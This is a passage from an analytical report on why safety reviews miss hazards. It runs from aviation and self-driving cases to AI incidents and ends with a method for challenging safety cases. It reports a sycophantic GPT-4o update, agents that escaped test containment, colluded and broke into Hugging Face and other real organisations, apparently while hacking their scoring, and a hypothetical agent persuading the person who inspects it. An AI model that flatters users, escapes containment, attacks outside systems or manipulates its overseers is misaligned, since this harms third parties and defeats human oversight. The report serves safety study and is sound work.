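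The assumption was consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and Boeing used it for all its models. An engineer who relied on it was following accepted practice in her field, but a human-factors specialist might have asked whether it still held when several alarms went off together.

### How the review was divided

After the crashes, the FAA convened an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR). The JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces part of the problem to a rule for new versions of existing aircraft, which requires the manufacturer to reassess only the parts it has changed and the areas those changes affect. The JATR concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, and that the rule worked for separate changes but did not deal adequately with the cumulative effect of many changes,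 interactions between systems, or human factors.

The documents Boeing submitted to the FAA had a similar weakness. The panel found that they did not evaluate MCAS as a complete, integrated function (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*). Reviewers could find the pieces, but no single analysis traced a bad sensor reading through the software and the alarms to the pilot's response.

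MCAS also changed during development. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed and later extended it to low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. After deciding in March 2016 to revise the system, Boeing had pilots try the new version in a simulator and kept the old hazard rating. But in the tests the NTSB describes, Boeing assessed only how pilots responded to the tail movement, regardless of its cause. Repeating such a test would not have revealed the effect of the other alarms.

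The JATR's chairman asked whether poor communication was partly responsible for the failure to consider what the change might lead to. The panel's evidence does not settle this, but a US House of Representatives committee later found evidence that some important facts had not reached everyone who needed them. In its 2020 report on the aircraft's design and certification, the committee said that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, compared with the usual assumption of four, and had considered the result catastrophic. According to the committee, Boeing did not give this finding to the FAA. The 737 MAX may therefore be an example of a failure to share facts as well as a failure to test an assumption.

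Divisions between disciplines are only part of the explanation. The panel also found signs of "undue pressure" on Boeing employees who approved design changes on the FAA's behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., ‘Undue Pressure’ from Boeing for 737 Max* (2019). Such pressure can stop people from raising doubts they already have. These reports do not establish whether better links between the disciplines would have been enough to change the design.

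The remedies still focus on those links. The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert a failure might set off when predicting how pilots will respond. It also wanted better methods for testing these predictions, developed with human-factors experts. The JATR recommended that manufacturers evaluate each change in the context of the whole aircraft, which it defined to include the pilots and the maintenance crew.

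### The Uber test car

A similar assumption had already contributed to a death involving AI. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

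The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then suppressed braking for one second. The engineers had built in this delay to stop the car from reacting violently to false alarms, and they relied on the operator to act in a real emergency.

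The operator was looking at her phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash. Her job was to watch a system that nearly always worked, and people do this badly because their attention drifts when nothing happens. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Managers could have checked recordings from inside the cars to see whether operators were watching the road, but they rarely did. Uber had also disabled the car manufacturer's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

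Specialists could defend each choice within their own field. A software engineer could justify the delay by pointing to the operator, and an operations manager could justify using a single operator because the car mostly drove itself. The unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to compare the two arguments. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

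A safety manager might not have prevented the crash. To do so, she would have needed to know about the one-second delay, understand what the operator had to do because of it, and have the authority to change either the delay or the operator's task. But no new research was needed to see the conflict between the two, because a person who has stopped paying attention cannot take over within a second.

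### How AI teams work across roles

Interviews with people who build AI products suggest that gaps similar to those described in accident reports are common in ordinary work. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2022), Nadia Nahar and colleagues interviewed 45 practitioners from 28 organisations about how data scientists, software engineers and others worked together. Trouble arose mainly when these groups had to agree on what the model should do, negotiate over training data, or build the model into a product.

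Divisions between teams left gaps in testing, among other work. Some model developers thought their responsibility ended when they handed over a model and its accuracy figures. The product team then had to test a system whose central part it did not fully understand, and it was often unclear who should test the whole system. Uber had a comparable gap, but the whole system there included a person.

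Wesley Deng and colleagues studied work on fairness, meaning efforts to stop AI systems from treating some groups of people worse than others. For a 2023 paper, they interviewed 23 practitioners from 17 companies and held design workshops with them. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, summarise one of the main findings, that practitioners often had to do "bridging work" to overcome differences in how each role understood and evaluated fairness. For example, a data scientist may want a number to measure, while a designer wants to know which customers will be harmed, and someone has to translate between them. Deng and colleagues found that many people did this on top of their official jobs. Some attached fairness questions to reviews that the company already required, such as privacy assessments, which got the questions asked, but the practitioners worried that this distorted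 the questions.

Ren and colleagues, who interviewed people involved in red-teaming, cite two further obstacles from earlier research. Companies often limit experts in the field where a system will operate to collecting data, and give them little say in its design. Reorganisations also break up relationships between teams and cause them to lose knowledge of past decisions. If the link between disciplines depends on one person's informal contacts, a company can lose it without noticing when that person changes jobs.

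These studies report what practitioners experienced and remembered. None counted the risks that teams missed because of poor collaboration, and people who agree to an interview about collaboration may have more complaints than most. Fairness reviews also differ from reviews of catastrophic risk, in which security staff and outside evaluators may play a larger role. The interviews are fairly convincing evidence that the gaps exist, but weak evidence of how much harm they cause.

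### The case for specialists

A committee of generalists could read the whole safety argument but might miss flaws that take specialist knowledge to find. A generalist could have read Boeing's assessment without finding anything wrong, because its assumptions matched the regulator's guidance. Reviewers need detailed knowledge of the aircraft to see that one bad sensor would also make the speed and altitude readings disagree, and a different kind of knowledge to predict how long a pilot will need to make sense of all this. Two of the JATR's criticisms of the FAA were about a lack of in-depth knowledge. It thought the agency had assigned too few specialists to the new design, and said that the agency's poor knowledge of MCAS had kept it from assessing Boeing's plans properly, according to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

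Giving everyone all the information also has drawbacks. In Stasser and Titus's groups with complete profiles, each student had read 48 facts, far fewer than the evidence behind a risk report contains. After the discussion, the students remembered less of the negative information about the winning candidate than before. The researchers tentatively suggest that they had too much to take in, and that they simplified matters in discussion by concentrating on what favoured the leading candidate.

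Some separation can also protect a specialist's judgement. In another experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61% of participants who did not know the other members' preferences solved a hidden profile, compared with 28% of those who had been told. An operations specialist who hears that all her colleagues support the launch may interpret her own evidence differently. This is a reason to let specialists reach their own conclusions before they meet, though they still have to exchange their evidence afterwards.

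Specialists can challenge one another's work without mastering one another's fields. Someone who studies pilots' behaviour could have challenged the rating of MCAS without reading its code if an engineer had given her the full list of alarms that a failed sensor would set off. But the engineer would have had to realise that the list mattered to someone outside her own team.

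## What did safety reviews miss in recent AI incidents?

These explanations can be tried on real safety reviews from three incidents, because the AI companies involved published accounts of what their staff had known beforehand. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a security test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three real organisations during tests that the company had thought were cut off from the internet.

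### Warnings look clearer afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an event happened to see it as more predictable than it was. The chess players who already knew the quickest win made a similar mistake when they overestimated how many of their peers would find it. An investigator who knows how an incident ended will search the records for signs of that outcome and usually find some.

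Suppose a company has 300 open safety concerns, each with a one in a hundred chance of leading to a serious incident within a year. About three will. After each incident, an investigator will find that somebody had raised the concern and that managers had let it wait. Anyone who reads only those three files may conclude that the managers ignored clear warnings, although about 297 other concerns that looked just as serious led to no serious incident. To judge the managers fairly, one would have to know what other concerns were open and what acting on all of them would have required. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic included a list of other open concerns in its account.

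That doesn't excuse every missed warning. Some evidence is strong enough to act on regardless of what else is going on, and some checks take so little effort that a company should do them even without a warning.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. Besides praising users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised the problem by 27 April and began restoring the older version the next day.

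OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed a new model before launch. Staff ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, checked it for safety, and ran an A/B test to measure how a small number of users liked it. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to it, which OpenAI informally called a "vibe check". The test questions and the A/B test gave good results, but some of the designers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they couldn't pin down why. OpenAI weighed their concern against the good results and decided to launch the model.

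OpenAI wrongly assumed that answers people like are good for them. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI thinks the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also measures such ratings in its A/B tests, so it was judging the update partly by the standard it had trained the model to meet. A model that had learned to please people would do well on that test because it pleased them, even when its answers were bad for them.

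Several people at OpenAI could have tested the assumption. Researchers there were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had explicitly asked the hands-on testers to look for it, and some testers worried more about tone and style. One of the researchers could have written conversations in which a user proposes something foolish, and counted how often the model agreed. The testers might also have noticed more if told what to look for, as with the radiologists and the brain scans.

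OpenAI's account partly supports the view that silos were to blame, since what the research teams knew had not reached the people deciding on the launch. It doesn't suggest that familiarity was the cause, because the designers who noticed something wrong knew the model's intended behaviour very well. OpenAI mentions no deadline, but time pressure may still have played a part. The clearest failure was in weighing conflicting evidence, and OpenAI says it made the wrong call. The testers had too little of what the bank regulators call influence, though they had also given the decision-makers little information to act on.

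It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, and doesn't say how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers had doubts about every update, their doubts about this one carried little information.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Under this policy, managers could block a launch over a concern that no measurement supports, but they would still have to decide how strong the concern must be.

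### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off several safeguards that protect its public products because it wanted to see the models' full ability, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The safety of the test therefore depended heavily on preventing the agents from reaching the open internet or one another. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

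OpenAI staff had seen signs that containment was failing on three occasions before the break-in:

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and agents using the internet without permission | No response reported |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents in a security test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
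| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July |

The responders in June had traced the alert to its source and knew that agents were communicating, but they judged this to be less serious than it was. OpenAI doesn't report their reasoning. Perhaps odd behaviour by an agent in a hacking test looked like part of the test. The normalisation of deviance is another possible explanation, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the responders knew what the other team had seen in May.

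The evidence for silos is stronger. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that the agents had been exchanging messages, or what this meant. Other staff had known for weeks, much as in a hidden profile. OpenAI also says that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists in alignment, safety, security and the later stages of training.

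The restart on 7 July shows why the mix of specialists mattered. OpenAI's responders closed the gaps and restored the service, as security engineers do after a compromise, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. An alignment researcher with the same facts might have asked why the agents had tried to get out, and whether they would try again. OpenAI had tested its repairs against the flaws it knew of, but its argument for restarting depended on the stronger assumption that agents which had got past one barrier would not find a way past another.

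The agents had a reason to keep trying. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks, but 93% of those that the agents discussed with one another. The test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and AI researchers have known for years that models sometimes cheat to earn a reward. Someone who combined these facts might have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would look for help outside the test. But OpenAI calculated the 93% figure only after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

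OpenAI already had a cross-functional body, its Safety Advisory Group, which assesses what the company's most advanced models can do and whether safeguards are adequate. Such a group can challenge only the assumptions that someone brings to it, and OpenAI doesn't say whether this one had examined the test environment before July.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The observation in May might have been one oddity among many, and hard to recognise as a warning without hindsight. But the finding of 5 July, that an unknown party had administrator control of an internal service, would alarm any organisation and gave staff enough information to justify a longer stop. The two-day turnaround might suggest time pressure, but OpenAI gives no reason for the restart date.

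After the incident, OpenAI began putting several independent barriers around high-risk tests, and extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning from internal coding work to training and evaluations. The most severe alerts now reach staff at any hour, and the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule reverses the default in June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who decides to stop or restart work.

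OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. It developed that monitoring in response to the incident, so detecting the same incident is weak evidence of how well it works. Even an alarm might not have been enough, because staff had received one in June and let the test continue.

### Sealed test environments that weren't sealed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the transcripts of 141,006 of its own security-test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three organisations unrelated to the tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the test environments, built by an outside company called Irregular, were connected to the internet. Anthropic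 attributes this to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and says that neither knew about the open connection.

Finding the fault did not require rare expertise. A network engineer at either company could have checked the connection before the first run, and Anthropic says careful checks of this kind could have prevented the incidents. Both companies also left evidence unexamined in transcripts or network logs, which they could have reviewed more thoroughly. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after each evaluation.

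In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the earliest incident, from April, had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The delay was actually longer, because in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

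Responsibility was divided between Anthropic and Irregular, but Anthropic doesn't say exactly how. Irregular chose the fictional targets and built the environments. Anthropic supplied the models and the statement that there was no internet access. Anthropic doesn't say which company had agreed to verify that statement, or what each believed the other had checked. It says it is making the fixes as if it alone were responsible, following the practice of a "blameless postmortem", which looks for causes without assigning blame. That is a sensible way to decide on repairs, but it doesn't establish who was at fault. Irregular was also carrying out its own investigation. Whatever the two companies had agreed, Anthropic knew the models would run without their usual safeguards against misuse, so it had a strong reason to verify the containment itself.

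The test environments may have escaped attention because, as Anthropic observes, a test range full of fictional companies can seem low-risk. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had begun a company-wide effort to strengthen its security in April and reassigned about 150 product engineers to it. Anthropic acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

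The evidence best supports a diagnosis of plain error combined with a silo between two organisations rather than two departments. There is little evidence on whether familiarity contributed. One partner built the environments in all four incidents, so Anthropic may have come to trust its work without checking it, but the company doesn't say so.

There is some indirect evidence that time pressure contributed to what reviews missed. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error, faster than it could vet them. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings about them as false alarms. When the company froze changes for about a month, it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems. It suspects that flaws in training may have contributed to the models' behaviour in the incidents. But these findings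 concern training, and are not evidence that haste caused anyone to overlook the open connection in Irregular's tests.

Hindsight is a weaker excuse here than in either of OpenAI's cases, because nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had to pick out the one important warning from hundreds. They could have made a routine check without any warning. Anthropic says it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A company can't make every simple check that people think of after an incident, but checking that layer should have been a high priority.

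Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the network settings before every evaluation, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor the model while it works so they can stop it. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If the environment is misconfigured, the statement is false and may mislead the model, but the instruction still applies.

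### A diagnosis that changed within six weeks

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything they encountered was simulated. In September, it withdrew that judgement, which had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Closer study suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Anthropic now also blamed recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a task. Its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

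The first diagnosis was itself a safety argument, and it assumed without testing that a model's written reasoning reliably showed what the model believed. Anthropic says it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents. If it had kept to that diagnosis, it might have fixed the network settings and done less about the models.

In late July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 model and deliberately gave it internet access. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic later replayed one incident with changes and published the results on 23 October. Inserting an explicit warning about harm to real people before the attack began cut the share of replays in which the model attacked from 83% to 13%.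 Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers added clear evidence that the people were real. These figures come from one model in one situation, but they suggest that testers should set limits beforehand and be able to halt a run themselves.

Anthropic's search of its transcripts was still producing new findings in October. The company reported that its agents had tried to get into or interfere with US government websites, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Anthropic has since stopped running some public evaluations and moved others offline or rebuilt them so they don't reach live websites.

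### Who should establish the cause?

Most of what is known about these failures comes from the companies responsible for them. In the summer of 2026, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly.

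Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned remedies would address it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

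The outside investigation at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises, with access to about 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. This matters for prevention because keeping the answers out of reach would not remove an agent's incentive to find out how it is scored.

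OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. The earlier events in training, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies were outside their scope. Their work is therefore good independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but the explanation of why staff let the tests continue in June and restarted them in July still depends on OpenAI's own account.

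METR's proposed questions, as The Decoder reports them, also mostly concern the models and their training. To find out why a safety review failed, investigators would also have to ask who knew what on each date, what other alerts were open, and who had the authority to stop the work. Interviews with staff could answer these questions. METR has more freedom to ask them under its agreement with Anthropic, which runs for an initial eight weeks and, according to Anthropic, allows employees to share confidential information. For example, METR could ask Anthropic's staff who they thought was checking whether Irregular's environments were sealed.

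## How do specialists test one another's reasoning, step by step?

People at OpenAI and Anthropic had the skills to test the assumptions that failed in 2025 and 2026, but the companies' reviews did not require anyone to do so. A procedure can assign that work, and two methods from safety engineering can help. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a way to set out a safety case and search it for reasons to doubt it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), described in a 2018 handbook by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, looks for ways harm can arise in systems that include people as well as machines. Reviewers can combine the two in eight steps, from stating the decision to recording what became of each doubt. Nobody has tested this exact combination, so the case for it rests on the reasons for each step.

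Suppose a company wants an AI agent to write changes to the software behind its main product. The agent's developers argue that this is safe because "a human approves every change". Four reviewers, one each from operations, human factors, security and the technical staff, have to test that argument.

### State the decision and the claim

Whether the agent is safe depends on what the company wants to do with it, so the reviewers ask the manager in charge to write down the decision. She has to decide whether the agent may change the live product from 1 November to 31 January, with its present tools and permissions. The reviewers then ask the developers exactly what they are claiming. After some discussion, the developers write that the agent's changes in those three months will not cause an outage longer than an hour or expose customers' data, and they list human approval as a reason to believe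 this claim.

The dates matter because a new version of the agent could make the argument obsolete. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case stays valid and which decision it supports. The developers also have to choose between making a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker one with more, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out.

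The reviewers next lay out the argument in Claims-Argument-Evidence notation, or CAE. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is an observation, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims (subclaims) support a larger one. Many arguments also need a side-claim, a condition without which the step fails. Engineers usually draw all this as a tree, but an indented list will do:

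- **Main claim:** From 1 November to 31 January, the agent's changes will not cause an outage longer than an hour or expose customers' data.
  - **Subclaim:** A human approves every change.
    - **Evidence:** September's log shows an approval for every change.
  - **Side-claim:** An approver who sees a harmful change will reject it.
    - **Evidence:** none.
  - **Side-claim:** The agent can do harm only through the changes it submits.
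    - **Evidence:** none.

The developers had written down only the subclaim and its evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding side-claims until the lower claims, if true, guarantee the one above them. Anyone who doubts the conclusion must then doubt one of the written statements, which is easier to investigate than general unease.

In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) also separate what a piece of evidence is from what it means. September's log records that someone pressed a button for each change. The developers took it to mean that someone had checked each change, which is a further claim that needs its own support.

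### Draw the system, including the people

The four reviewers draw a diagram of the system together so that they are all judging the same thing. In STPA, they start with the losses they want to prevent, here long outages and exposed data. They then list hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. One hazard is a faulty change running in the live product. Next they draw every person, team or program that controls something else, with one arrow for each instruction and another for the information that comes back.

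*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might send secret code to outsiders. Mylius's diagram includes the agent, the programs that monitor it, a person who inspects suspicious work, and the team that can shut the agent down. He treats the whole company as the system and the internet as its environment.

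In the coding example, the agent writes a change and a short summary of it. After automatic tests run, an approver looks at both and accepts or rejects the change. Another program puts accepted changes into the live product, and an engineer on duty can reverse them. When the reviewers look for the arrows that bring information back, they notice that nobody tells approvers when a change they accepted later caused a fault, so approvers have no way to learn from their mistakes.

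The operations specialist adds numbers to the drawing. The agent submits 600 changes each working day, and four approvers spend two hours each on them. That gives 8 hours, or 28,800 seconds, so an approver has an average of 48 seconds for each change, assuming no breaks. Any change that takes five minutes leaves less time for the others.

She found this out by asking how many changes arrive and how many hours people have for them. If she had asked "Do we have enough approvers?", the manager could honestly have said yes because no queue builds up, but that may be only because approvers accept changes so quickly.

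### Read alone before anyone talks

Each reviewer reads the full argument alone and writes down every doubt before hearing anyone else's. In hidden-profile experiments, people who knew their colleagues' preferences solved the problem less often, and members often didn't share facts that only they knew. If each reviewer hands in a written list, the group will at least see those facts.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues did this reading before they modelled the system, which kept them from adopting one another's view of it. Drawing the system first has a different advantage, because people find more errors in a text when they already have some understanding of it. A team that draws first should put only facts in the drawing and save opinions for the lists.

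In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) accept doubts as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" and treat them as defeaters that nobody has investigated yet. Some of OpenAI's testers had a doubt like this about the update that flattered users, and the company launched it anyway. Under Assurance 2.0, the safety case would have stayed incomplete until someone found the problem, showed that there was none, or explicitly accepted the risk.

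In the example, the human-factors specialist writes "Can anyone read code that fast?" and the security specialist writes "What do approvers actually look at?" These questions are good enough for a first list, but before the group can investigate them, someone has to name the statement each one concerns and the evidence that would settle it.

### List the ways harm could happen, then compare

The reviewers don't look at the developers' list of dangers yet. The chess players who knew one solution kept looking at the squares it involved, and a reviewer who has just read the list may likewise keep returning to the dangers on it. Some teams use a premortem at this point, imagining that the plan has failed and writing down why.

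STPA offers more specific prompts. For each instruction in the drawing, the reviewers ask how it could lead to a hazard in four situations, and call each answer an unsafe control action. They begin with the approver's decision:

| Situation | Unsafe control action in the example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the instruction | The approvers go home, and the program accepts waiting changes after 24 hours |
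| Someone gives it and it causes harm | An approver accepts a harmful change |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | An approver accepts a change before the tests have finished |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | An approval stays valid after the agent has edited the change |

The first and last of these can happen even when nothing breaks. The program that accepts changes after 24 hours works as its designers intended, and they may have wanted to avoid delays.

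The reviewers then work out what could cause each unsafe action. In one scenario from Mylius's analysis, the person who inspects the agent's suspicious work wrongly passes it as trustworthy because the agent has persuaded her. A channel lets the agent show her persuasive text, and she, like anyone, can be persuaded. No second person checks her decisions, and she never swaps roles with a colleague, so the agent can build a relationship with her. The danger comes from the combination of the channel, which a security engineer could have found, and her susceptibility to persuasion, which a psychologist could have found. In another scenario, staff detect an attempt to send out code but delay the shutdown because an important project has to finish and security staff lack the authority to insist.

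When the reviewers open the developers' list, it has a single entry, a careless approver. The reviewers have found two dangers that the developers missed, the automatic acceptance and the approval that outlasts an edit. If the developers had listed a danger that no reviewer had thought of, the reviewers would need to ask why they missed it, since they may have missed others for the same reason.

Mylius shows that STPA can produce detailed scenarios involving people, organisations and software. His analysis is weaker evidence that STPA finds more than other methods do, because he compared his results with a published sketch of a safety case that was not meant to be exhaustive, and no second team analysed the same system without STPA. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Google judged that finding these defects earlier would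 probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but Google made that judgement after the incidents, when hindsight makes prevention look easier.

The results also depend on what reviewers include in the drawing. If they leave out the engineer who can reverse a change, STPA won't prompt them to ask what happens when that engineer is asleep. But including everything produces a very long list. Mylius had 18 hazards for a single threat and examined only one closely. He suggests that teams begin with the worst losses. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA into a guideline for AI that accounts for the systems' opacity and uncertain abilities.

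### Attack each claim and each inference

The reviewers now have a list of doubts and dangers, and they turn each one into a defeater aimed at a particular part of the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds, according to what they attack:

| Kind | What it attacks | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Three changes went live in September by an emergency route that skips both the approval and the log |
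| Undermining | The evidence | An approver can accept twenty changes with one click, and the log shows twenty approvals |
| Undercutting | The step from one to the other | An approver with 48 seconds may accept a harmful change without noticing |

Bloomfield and Rushby use only the terms "rebutting" and "undercutting", and count weak evidence as undercutting. Whatever the names, it helps to know what a defeater attacks, because the repairs differ. The emergency route makes the subclaim false, so the developers must change the claim or close the route. They need a better log to address the single click, but no log will fix the problem with the 48 seconds.

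Assurance 2.0 also separates exact defeaters from exploratory ones. An exact defeater states the opposite of a claim, such as "Some changes go live without approval", so the claim is false if the defeater is true. An exploratory defeater gives some other reason for doubt, such as "The developers may have overlooked a route into the live product". If it proves true, the claim loses its support but may still be correct.

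The human-factors specialist wants to know how many planted errors approvers catch at their normal pace. She has engineers write 30 faulty changes and mixes them with ordinary ones over two weeks, with a block that keeps the faulty ones out of the live product. The approvers catch 18. If she had asked them whether they check changes carefully, they would probably have said yes and meant it. Planting all 30 in one afternoon could also have misled her, because the approvers would soon have realised something was going on and looked harder than usual.

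The security specialist asks whether approvers rely on information that an adversary could influence. She watches them work and finds that they mostly read the agent's summary, because they don't have time to read the code. The agent wrote that summary partly from bug reports, which any customer can send in. So a hostile outsider or a misaligned agent might affect what approvers believe about a change. Asking "Is the approval tool secure?" would have been less useful, because it would have led her to check passwords and permissions, which could all be in order even if the summary was misleading.

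The technical specialist asks whether the tasks in the developers' tests resemble the agent's real work. In the tests, the agent did well on 200 small repairs, each in a single file, but in September a third of its actual changes affected several parts of the product at once. This specific question is more useful than "How do you know your tests cover everything?", which the developers could not have answered usefully because no tests cover everything. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) argues that a challenger should give reasons and say where the doubt applies, since nobody can properly evaluate or answer a challenge without them.

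Reviewers also have to judge how much a piece of evidence is worth. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure that they describe, for evidence *e* and claim *c*, is:

(P(*e* if *c* is true) − P(*e* if *c* is false)) ÷ (P(*e* if *c* is true) + P(*e* if *c* is false))

Suppose the claim is that approvers check each change carefully. The log will contain an approval for every change that went live through the approval tool, whether approvers check carefully or click without reading. The probability of seeing this log is therefore 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the result is (1 − 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0, and the log is no evidence of careful checking. The planted errors are much better evidence, because careful approvers will catch far more of them than careless ones. Bloomfield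 and Rushby don't recommend calculating such numbers in most cases. A reviewer can instead ask whether she would expect the same evidence if the claim were false.

With dozens of defeaters, the team has to choose where to start. Barrett and colleagues propose weighing how likely each one is to prove true, how much it would then damage the argument, and how much work it would take to resolve. The defeater about the 48 seconds would rank near the top, because the whole argument depends on the approvers and the calculation took a minute.

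### Write the opposite case

Developers can answer twenty defeaters one at a time without noticing that the argument as a whole has become weak. A counter-case, a complete argument that the main claim is false, makes that weakness easier to see. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write it, whose viewpoint may raise unexpected doubts. The team has an easier task than the developers, because one strong reason is enough to show that a system is unsafe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote three counter-cases in their review, one arguing against relying on human oversight.

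A counter-case for the coding agent might start with the 39,000 changes it will submit in 13 weeks of five working days. If one in 1,000 contains a serious fault, there will be 39 faults, and approvers who catch 18 out of 30 will miss about 16. If one in ten of those causes a long outage or exposes data, the company should expect 1.6 such events in three months. The chance of at least one is about 79%, so the main claim is probably false.

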